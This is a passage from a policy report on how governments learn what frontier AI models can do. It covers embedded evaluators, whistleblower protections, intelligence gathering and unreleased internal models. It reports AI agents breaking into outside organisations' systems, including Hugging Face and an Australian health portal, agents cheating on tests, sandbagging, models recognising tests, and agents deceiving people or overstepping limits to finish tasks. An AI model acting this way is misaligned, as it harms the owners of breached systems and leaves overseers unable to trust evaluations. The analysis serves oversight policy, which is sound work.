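The designation may have contributed to the Treasury's delay in getting Mythos Preview, but Anthropic was also giving the model to very few organizations. The designation did not cut the government off completely, since some analysts at the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, were using Mythos by June. The export order, not the designation, threatened their access.

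The designation therefore seems to have harmed ordinary government use more than specialist testing. It could do more damage over time if Anthropic's cleared engineers moved to other work, because replacing them could take most of a year. NSPM-11's exception for testing would help, but an agency head would have to defend it to a White House in conflict with the company.

### Hiring researchers or borrowing them

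The main American law on borrowing staff, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, lets federal agencies take people on loan from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to four years. It does not cover ordinary companies, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have separate exchange programs that do. Any agency can also appoint an outside expert for up to 130 days a year while the expert keeps another job, or hire someone outright.

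In 2026 the administration tried to make hiring easier. According to the Congressional Research Service, Executive Order 14409 directed the government's personnel office to expand the ways cybersecurity specialists can join the U.S. Tech Force, which recruits technologists for temporary government jobs. NSPM-11 directed agencies to use special pay and hiring powers, and called for a reserve of AI experts outside government who could help when needed.

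British departments can borrow staff from companies under an ordinary secondment agreement, in which the person usually remains the company's employee. UK AISI has mostly hired people directly, often on fixed-term contracts. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at CAISI.

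Former AI company employees who join government contribute mainly skill, because confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law generally prevent them from describing a former employer's unpublished work. They know how to get a model to show its full ability, what tests a company is likely to have run, and which answers should prompt more questions. An official who has never trained a model may not know that a company keeps a version without safeguards, and so may never ask for it. Former employees' knowledge goes out of date quickly, since someone who left a company two years ago has never worked with its current training methods.

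Conflict-of-interest rules limit how much agencies can use people hired from AI companies. It is a crime for a US federal official to work on a matter that affects their own finances, unless an exemption or waiver applies. A researcher who owns Anthropic shares would normally have to sell them or stay out of decisions about Anthropic, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell. Federal ethics rules generally bar new officials from matters involving a company that employed them in the past year, unless the agency gives permission. An agency that refused permission would have to keep a new recruit away from the company they know best until their knowledge was a year old.

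The pay gap makes recruitment harder. The ordinary federal salary scale stops a little below $200,000, and UK AISI has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Experienced researchers at frontier companies can earn several times as much, mostly in shares. Some people accept lower pay because they think the work is important, but if they expect to return to the industry, they have a reason not to offend a future employer. Elizabeth Kelly, who led CAISI when it was the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Nothing suggests that she favored the company while in office, but agencies can't easily rule out that the prospect of an industry job influences their staff.

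Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost his job over the opposite concern. The White House removed him in April 2026, four days after he started running CAISI. Transformer describes him as highly respected and reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The government had reason to worry about his loyalty, since CAISI tests Anthropic's models, but it could have kept him out of decisions about the company. Very few people who haven't worked for a frontier company understand how to build a frontier model, so a rule against hiring these companies' former employees would leave CAISI with weak candidates. Burns's removal may also have discouraged others from leaving well-paid jobs to work for the government.

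In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. They agreed to serve about 120 hours a year and could keep their jobs. The Army said it would exclude them from decisions that could benefit their companies.

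An arrangement like this gets around the pay gap, but 120 hours is only three working weeks. The officers mainly advise the Army on using technology, and they have no duty to reveal what their companies' unreleased models can do. A few days after the ceremony, the Defense Department announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. There is no evidence that Weil influenced the contract, but the timing shows why such appointments attract suspicion. Full-time researchers who have sold their shares are more useful for testing models and have fewer conflicts of interest.

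### Evaluators inside companies

An evaluator working inside a company can follow its work as it happens, whereas a former employee's knowledge gradually goes out of date. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. His example was METR, a nonprofit that tests models. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) listed embedded evaluators as one of five principles for a law on frontier AI. A law could also require companies to admit government inspectors on similar terms.

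Visiting testers usually receive a nearly finished model for a few days or weeks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also notes that many risks depend on the company as well as the model. A tester with only the model can't tell whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or how managers respond to a warning. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is working to become an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face case is good evidence for it, since one of the models involved was still unreleased.

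Evaluators inside a company could watch a model develop during training, sit in on decisions about its release, and talk to staff. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes such access, but acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report it, or who should pay them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

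By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

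Their first months showed that what evaluators can publish depends on the terms of access. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR saw far more than Anthropic had shown the public in April, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. The report discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing.

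Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other AI developers. That is a reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep it from officials, who can go to prison for leaking trade secrets. A government evaluator with the same access could have passed the full evidence to the agencies responsible for national security.

OpenAI has been more cautious. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 to match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. It presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord of September. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

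The newsletter writer SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't act as a serious check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time, and the two organizations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts company staff. An accountant with similar ties might have to give up an audit. METR was open about the redactions, which counts in its favor, but it could not stop Anthropic from making them. Government inspectors with legal powers would be in a stronger position, as two older systems show.

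### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began posting resident inspectors at nuclear power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the program after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each plant normally has at least two. Federal rules give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and safety checks. The plant must provide them with an office, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to.

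Resident inspectors at a plant walk through the control room, read the logs, attend meetings and watch repairs. The plant has time to prepare for a visiting inspector, but a resident can notice that the same pump has broken three times or that managers keep postponing a repair. At an AI company, a resident could notice that staff had dropped a test after a bad result, or had started to rely on a new model before anyone had assessed it.

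Large American banks also have examiners who work with them all year, many in the banks' offices for long periods. They can read internal risk reports and loan files and question managers. In September, Amodei cited these examiners as a precedent for embedded evaluators.

| | Nuclear resident inspectors | Bank examiners | METR staff at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Federal bank regulators | A nonprofit |
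| Basis for access | Federal law and regulations | Federal law | Anthropic's agreement |
| What the public sees | Regular inspection reports | Very little, because examination findings are confidential | METR's reports, after Anthropic's redactions |
| What can follow a bad finding | The commission can shut the plant | The regulator can fine or restrict the bank | METR can publish its conclusions |

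Permanent access does not guarantee that inspectors will notice a problem. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on complex trades in London, even though dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information about the trades out of its reports to regulators. An evaluator at an AI company could likewise miss a secret project, especially if the company's staff decided which documents and meetings were relevant.

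Inspectors can also come to see things as the company does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its examiners had missed the problems that led to the financial crisis. Beim found that they deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up. One employee told him that this capture had been visible within three weeks. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, later said that the Fed had fired her in 2012 for refusing to soften a finding. The New York Fed denied this and a court dismissed her lawsuit, but her secret recordings included colleagues discussing how to avoid upsetting the bank.

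The problem can affect an entire agency. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check for cracks, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the lid of the reactor vessel. The commission's inspector general concluded that the commission had allowed the delay in large part to spare the company money.

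Regulators have ways to reduce capture. The nuclear commission moves its resident inspectors to another plant after at most seven years and bars them from owning shares in the companies they inspect. In the 2010s one of the main bank regulators began moving many of its examiners out of the banks' offices. Compulsory fees cover most of the cost of supervision in both industries, so companies fund the inspectors but can't choose them or stop paying them after a bad report. An AI law could copy the fees more easily than the rotation, because there are only a few frontier companies and very few people qualified to inspect them.

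Unlike nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, AI evaluators would also have no detailed set of rules to enforce. A nuclear plant has technical limits on temperature, pressure and broken equipment, so an inspector can point to a violation. Nobody has agreed on similar limits for AI models. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Without that expertise and those tests, an official who disagreed with a company's staff could have only an opinion to offer, even after years inside the company.

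Companies would have reasonable objections to government residents. An administration could use them to harass a company it disliked, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Evaluators with access to several companies would be attractive targets for spies and might accidentally carry ideas from one company to another. A law could limit these risks by giving the job to a civilian agency, restricting what residents may copy, and letting companies challenge demands in court.

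A small program would not cost much. Placing two evaluators at each of the five companies that have testing agreements with CAISI would take ten people. If each cost $300,000 a year, the total would be $3 million, a fifth of CAISI's 2026 budget. Evaluators with clearances could compare what a company knows about its model with what the government knows about weapons and foreign hackers, which METR's staff can't do without access to the classified information. But the government would first have to find ten American citizens who understand frontier models, own no shares in the companies, and will accept a federal salary.

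## Whistleblowers, incidents and intelligence gathering

Governments also learn about dangerous capabilities through events that no company planned, such as when an employee speaks up or a model breaks into someone else's computers. Foreign companies have little reason to let in American or British officials, so those governments have to test the foreign models they can obtain and rely on their intelligence agencies to learn about the rest.

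### Legal protection for whistleblowers

Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report a violation of some other law. Training an AI model with a dangerous capability is generally legal, so an engineer who thinks that a model could help someone make a pathogen, and that managers are ignoring the test results, may have no violation to report.

California's SB 53 partly fills this gap by barring frontier developers from punishing a covered employee for warning the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. The law also bars contracts that prevent such warnings and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. If an employee sues and shows that the warning contributed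 to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee even without the warning.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices a dangerous ability by accident may not qualify, and contractors do not. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly for reports of legal violations.

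The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. People can report directly to the authorities, and can go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. However, the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and a company that keeps a dangerous model for its own research may not be breaking any. A researcher in San Francisco would also struggle to enforce European rights against an American employer.

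US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a security vulnerability or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Someone whose employer retaliated could complain to the Labor Department, then sue, and could win back their job with double back pay. Employers could not make staff sign these rights away. The bill offers no rewards, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay a whistleblower up to 30 percent of what it collects from a case.

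### Confidentiality agreements and shares

AI researchers who speak out have a lot of money to lose, mostly in company shares. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the news site Vox reported them in May 2024, and said it had never taken back anyone's earned shares.

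Companies still routinely use confidentiality agreements, which they need to protect trade secrets. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee worried about a legal but dangerous project therefore has to guess whether a court would protect them, and a wrong guess can have serious consequences. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in 2026 over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). It is not publicly known whether they were trying to warn anyone.

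### What two departing employees revealed

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon argued the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers kept going because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

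The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". An official could learn as much from this as from the resignation, since Hubinger still worked there and knew the current research. But his estimate is a personal judgment and gives a testing agency nothing specific to look for.

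David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI in early October was more useful to officials. He had written the safety reports for 12 of the company's launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), and governments rely heavily on such reports. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes", and that he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it was improving its safeguards and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

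Neither Coxon nor Robinson appears to have disclosed a test result or an unreleased model's abilities. Departing employees can safely describe a company's culture, staffing and priorities, and their own fears. But the details officials most need are usually trade secrets, which a former employee can reveal only at serious legal risk or in a confidential report. Coxon trained models rather than assessing their risks, so SB 53 might not have protected him if he had made such a report while still employed.

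Resignations are a slow source of information. Robinson spoke after three and a half years at the company, and he criticized practices that had gone on for much of that time. People who resign in protest may be unusually worried or angry, so officials should treat what they say as a reason to ask the company for records.

### How the 2026 break-ins came to light

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. Most of the 2026 cases in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organizations' systems were found because someone searched for more cases after the first.

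Hugging Face, the first victim to go public, announced on July 16 that autonomous AI agents had attacked it, and OpenAI got in touch to ask whether it was affected. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to help cancel login credentials it had found while investigating a break-in on its own systems. Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realized that the attackers were its own agents. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs these events from a talk by OpenAI. OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

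The victim therefore knew about the attack before the developer knew it was responsible. OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out, as Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports. A stricter reporting law might not have helped officials during those weeks, because the company had not understood what was happening. Willison's timeline includes no notice to any government, and the FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*

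The hack involved an unreleased OpenAI model that the company called "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time (Alspach (2026), *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). Governments learned this from the incident, though no law had required OpenAI to publish it.

Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI's admission. A week later, on July 30, it disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organizations (Sinkewicz (2026), *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*). That was quick, but Anthropic searched only because of a competitor's accident. The first search was also incomplete. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September (Muncaster (2026), *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*) and said in October that its agents had tried to break into government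 websites (Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). It did not name the first three organizations, so outsiders can't ask them when they found out.

### What Australia was told

The Australian government waited much longer. On June 18, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for statistics on medicine spending got into a reporting service run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August while reviewing older records and told the agency on September 10, 84 days after the event, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

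Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that staff read the email the following day but did not tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, until September 15. Services Australia did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. Acting prime minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman earlier that month, and Marles said Altman did not mention the incident. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public about two weeks after the email arrived.

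OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a full account but admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner (Smalley and Greig (2026), *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It sent the email nearly four weeks after discovering the breach, and so would have missed even California's 15-day deadline if that law had applied. The government then lost almost two more weeks after the email arrived. A duty to report quickly achieves little if nobody has decided who should receive the report and what they should do with it. In November Australia announced plans for an AI safety regulator and a requirement that AI companies report hacks (Stanciuc (2026), *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*).

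Experts still disagree about how serious the access was. The Record found that the portal allowed guests to run queries, so the agent may partly have been using the site as intended. OpenAI says the model also ran commands and retrieved credentials but did not access individual records. Neither the company nor the government had released the activity logs by early October, so outsiders could not settle the question.

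### How much incidents reveal

By October 2 OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organizations and was still searching about 50 petabytes of data, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). OpenAI said the review could take months. Bot Mutiny reports that the work was costing more than $500,000 a day. A month of this work would use up CAISI's entire 2026 budget, so the center could not realistically do such a search itself.

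OpenAI also decides which cases to disclose. It started with cases where its models may have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It judged that one Australian agency's case did not meet its unpublished disclosure thresholds, but eventually told the agency.

Outsiders can find some cases on their own. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) spent 48 hours searching public data for traces of the agents. They found signs that the agents had probed a wider set of websites, including those of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the International Energy Agency. Some records were missing or inaccessible, so the researchers could not rule out that the agents had accessed sensitive data. A government agency could learn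 more from its own network logs, but only about attacks on its own systems.

Incidents are strong evidence that a model can do something, because the model has done it to a real target rather than one simplified for a test. They don't reliably show how often it happens, because officials hear about the attacks that a victim or company noticed, and the most skillful agents may be the least likely to leave a trace.

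### Testing Chinese open-weight models

CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, without waiting for an accident to show what the model can do. It can repeat a test as often as it likes, and the developer never sees the questions. It can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as a criminal might.

In its September 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models did better overall, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking. The safeguards differed even more. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. That weakness is serious for a business considering the model, but it matters less for stopping a capable attacker, who can strip the safeguards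 from any open-weight model.

In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. This gives officials a rough idea of how long they have before an ability they find in a closed American model becomes available to anyone. The estimate is an average across many skills, so a developer could catch up faster on a dangerous one.

Small samples make some of these results uncertain. Kimi K3, for example, completed the simulated company network attack only once in ten attempts. A model that succeeds 25% of the time on average would succeed once or not at all in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests. The result shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show much about how reliably it can do so.

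These tests are more trustworthy than a developer's own claims. They are also fast; the joint results on Kimi K3 came out a week after its release. But the tests begin only when the developer makes a model available, and they provide no information about stronger models it may be keeping for itself.

### Spying on closed and unreleased foreign models

Some Chinese companies also sell access to models without publishing the weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. Officials can test such a model as paying customers, but they can't ask questions that reveal secrets, because the company can read every question. The company can also change the model or close the account.

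Governments depend on intelligence to learn about foreign models that are not on sale. Nuclear weapons were easier to detect in one respect, because testing them produced fallout, and a newly trained model leaves nothing similar. In September 1949, an American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test within days of the explosion, although the CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

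The computers used to train AI are easier to see. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), and most AI chips are in relatively few large data centers. Satellites can photograph the buildings and their power supply but can't show what the computers are doing. Barnett warns that developers could spread training across many small sites, which intelligence agencies might then have to find. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability, by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year.

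Changes in where researchers work and what they publish can also reveal a secret program. Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government would struggle to recruit them secretly. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb.

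An informant inside a foreign company could pass on test results, though only for tests the company had run. Informants can also lie. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials relied on a defector code-named Curveball, who had invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. A claim about a secret AI model would be harder to check than his, because inspectors would have no trucks or laboratories to look for.

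American AI companies are another source of intelligence, because foreign developers use their products. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Records of such exchanges show which skills a foreign company is trying to copy. But Anthropic favors tighter controls on chip exports to China, so officials have reason to ask for the underlying data before relying on its claims.

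Intelligence gathering can't fill the gaps in what the US government knows about American companies, because long-standing rules sharply restrict how its intelligence agencies may collect information on them. Foreign spies, who don't face those restrictions, could learn about an unreleased American model before the US government does, much as Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project before Truman did.

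## What governments still cannot see

Leading AI companies nearly always have models that only their own staff can use, and the US government has no reliable way to learn what these models can do. The America First Policy Institute estimates that in early 2026 the companies' unreleased models were about two months ahead of the best public ones. Much of the delay before release occurs because, after training a model, a company spends weeks teaching it to refuse harmful requests, making it cheaper to run and improving its performance on important tasks. The company's engineers can use the model during those weeks.

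### Models that stay inside the company

An outside assessment is roughly consistent with the two-month estimate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to a machine-written summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best models that companies had publicly documented by May 19, nine weeks after the assessment ended. However, companies may document a model publicly without releasing it to the public, as Anthropic did in April when it published a long system card for Claude Mythos Preview but gave the model only to selected organizations.

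Some models take months to come out. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes another OpenAI model, which reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025 but was still months from release. OpenAI publicized both models early because their results were impressive, so officials at least knew they existed.

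On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal model it has no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. As of July 15, Anthropic considered Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so at least 30 days passed before the public heard of it. The America First Policy Institute cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If that was Model 2, the delay was about seven weeks. Officials may have heard sooner in private, but the review under Executive Order 14409 leads up to a release, and Anthropic was not planning one.

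A company that has released nothing is even harder to follow. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, had not released a model by mid-2026, and the America First Policy Institute writes that the government cannot see what it is doing. California's heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue and the FRONTIER Act's at $50 million. A company without a product is unlikely to reach either figure. The revoked 2023 order would have covered such a company once it planned a large enough training run, because the order's threshold depended only on computing power. Lawmakers could close this gap by dropping the revenue test for companies that spend heavily on training.

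Whether the gap between internal and public models grows will depend on what companies gain from holding models back. AI Frontiers argues that a company whose model speeds up its own research has good reason not to sell that model to competitors. Google, for example, has a coding assistant that only its employees can use. But companies also need revenue to pay for the next model, and customers will leave if a rival sells something better. Limited releases like that of Mythos Preview let a company earn some money and goodwill while the public still has no access. The America First Policy Institute thinks these releases are probably widening the gap.

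### How much a two-month lag hides

In a November 2026 post on how fast models are improving at AI research, METR estimated that the length of the tasks models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. On this trend, unreleased models with a two-month lead would be 0.56 doublings ahead (2 divided by 3.6), so they could complete tasks about 1.5 times as long as released models can.

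| Lead of unreleased models | Factor if task length doubles every 3.6 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |

If the best public model can complete tasks that take a person 20 hours, an unreleased model two months ahead could complete tasks that take a person about 29 hours, and one four months ahead could complete tasks that take about 43.

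These figures are only illustrative. They depend on the assumptions that internal and public models improve at the same steady rate and that dangerous abilities follow the same trend, although METR measured mostly software tasks. Longer tasks are also not necessarily more dangerous. A model that can complete 29-hour tasks instead of 20-hour ones may be no better at helping someone make a pathogen, but it might start to finish network attacks that earlier models usually left unfinished.

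The last column uses the rate that AI Frontiers cited from METR in August 2025, when task length was doubling roughly every seven months. Officials who learned of a model two months late then missed about as much progress as they would now miss in one month. To be no further behind than in 2025, they would have to learn about new models in half the time. The 30 days of government access in Executive Order 14409 cover, at best, the second half of a two-month lag.

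### Three ways to cover unreleased models

The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any model that matches or beats their best existing one on the government's classified hacking benchmark, even if it is unfinished. It suggests three ways to do this. Officials could interpret Executive Order 14409, which already mentions models under development, as requiring companies in the voluntary program to provide such a model immediately. The president could require top companies to provide it. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, to the NSA, the Treasury, CAISI and other offices on benchmark scores, the computing power used to run unreleased models, and security weaknesses.

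A broader voluntary program would not cover a company that declined to join, and Safe Superintelligence has no release for the government to delay. Requiring companies to take part would need a firmer legal basis than Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models rules out compulsory preclearance. Presidents have used the Defense Production Act to demand information about models, but demanding to use a model goes further, and a company could challenge it in court. Congress could settle the legal question by passing a law.

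The trigger is also hard to apply. The benchmark is classified, so a company without cleared staff can't run it to find out whether a model qualifies, and the government can't run it without the model. The institute's compulsory version is meant to solve this by also covering models that would probably qualify if tested, but the company would usually judge which models those are. Companies also constantly train new versions of their models. If each slight improvement on the previous best counted, the NSA could have to start a new review before it had finished the last one. Requiring a minimum improvement would reduce the number of reviews.

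The benchmark covers only hacking. The institute would add similar ones for biological weapons and other dangers once models become capable enough in those areas. But officials would need tests to know when models had reached that point, so it makes more sense to build them beforehand.

Giving more people access to unreleased models also creates more chances to steal them, a risk that worries the institute. Testing on the company's own computers would limit this risk, but officials could not safely use secret test questions there.

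Monthly reports would be the easiest of the three to start with. If a model were finished at a random point in the month, the next report would come about two weeks later, on average. On the same assumptions as before, that delay corresponds to a factor of 1.1 in task length, compared with 1.5 for waiting two months until release. With California's quarterly summaries, the average wait would be six weeks and the factor would be 1.3, and those summaries don't have to include test results. Monthly reports would still depend on what the company had tested and how honestly it described the results, so officials would need the right to ask for access afterwards.

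AI Frontiers also calls for compulsory disclosure about internal models and earlier testing by CAISI. It sees some benefit in the delay before release, because security companies could use the time to find and fix flaws before attackers get a similar model. Officials need information earlier, but pushing companies to release models sooner would take that time away.

### What short tests miss

An official who gets access to a model may have only days to find out what it can do. METR (2026) had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. It ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can catch inconsistencies in a company's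 account but is much less likely to catch something the company never noticed.

In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR would have needed harder tasks to find the limit. METR had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and it judged from several kinds of evidence that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone did not establish this. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, testers will have to write harder tasks several times a year.

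Short access also leaves testers little time for elicitation, which can make scores too low. Scores can also be too high if the model cheats. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that hacked the test or otherwise cheated in runs that looked successful. In METR's pilot assessment, this happened in at least 16 percent of such runs on tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, according to URIBurner. Testers who look only at the score would credit the model with an ability it may not have and miss that it found a flaw in their software, which a security agency would probably want to know about.

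Tests also miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks focused on set categories such as hacking and biological weapons.

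Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and companies have since revised some of the frameworks. But California and the EU now use these documents to hold companies to account. If a framework doesn't commit a company to looking beyond the usual categories, officials will have trouble faulting the company for missing something new. Open-ended red-teaming, in which specialists explore a model without a fixed list of questions, would help, but it takes more time than a benchmark and its results are harder to compare.

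### Models that recognize a test

A model can sometimes tell that it is in a test, perhaps because the situation looks artificial. If it then behaves better than it would in ordinary use, the test makes it look safer than it is. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

Companies and outside testers both take seriously the possibility that models recognize when they are being tested. In a March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, METR (2026) saw a risk that test recognition had weakened the results of the company's alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. But in the British investigation of Mythos 5, the model often mistook real people for simulated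 ones. A model that mistakes real use for a test may behave worse than usual, so officials can't assume that models will behave a little worse in real use than in tests.

One remedy is to rely more on what models do in ordinary work. In its pilot assessment, METR studied incidents drawn from published reports, its own testing, and private reports from companies. It gave little weight to tests of how models tend to behave or to staged demonstrations of bad behavior. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

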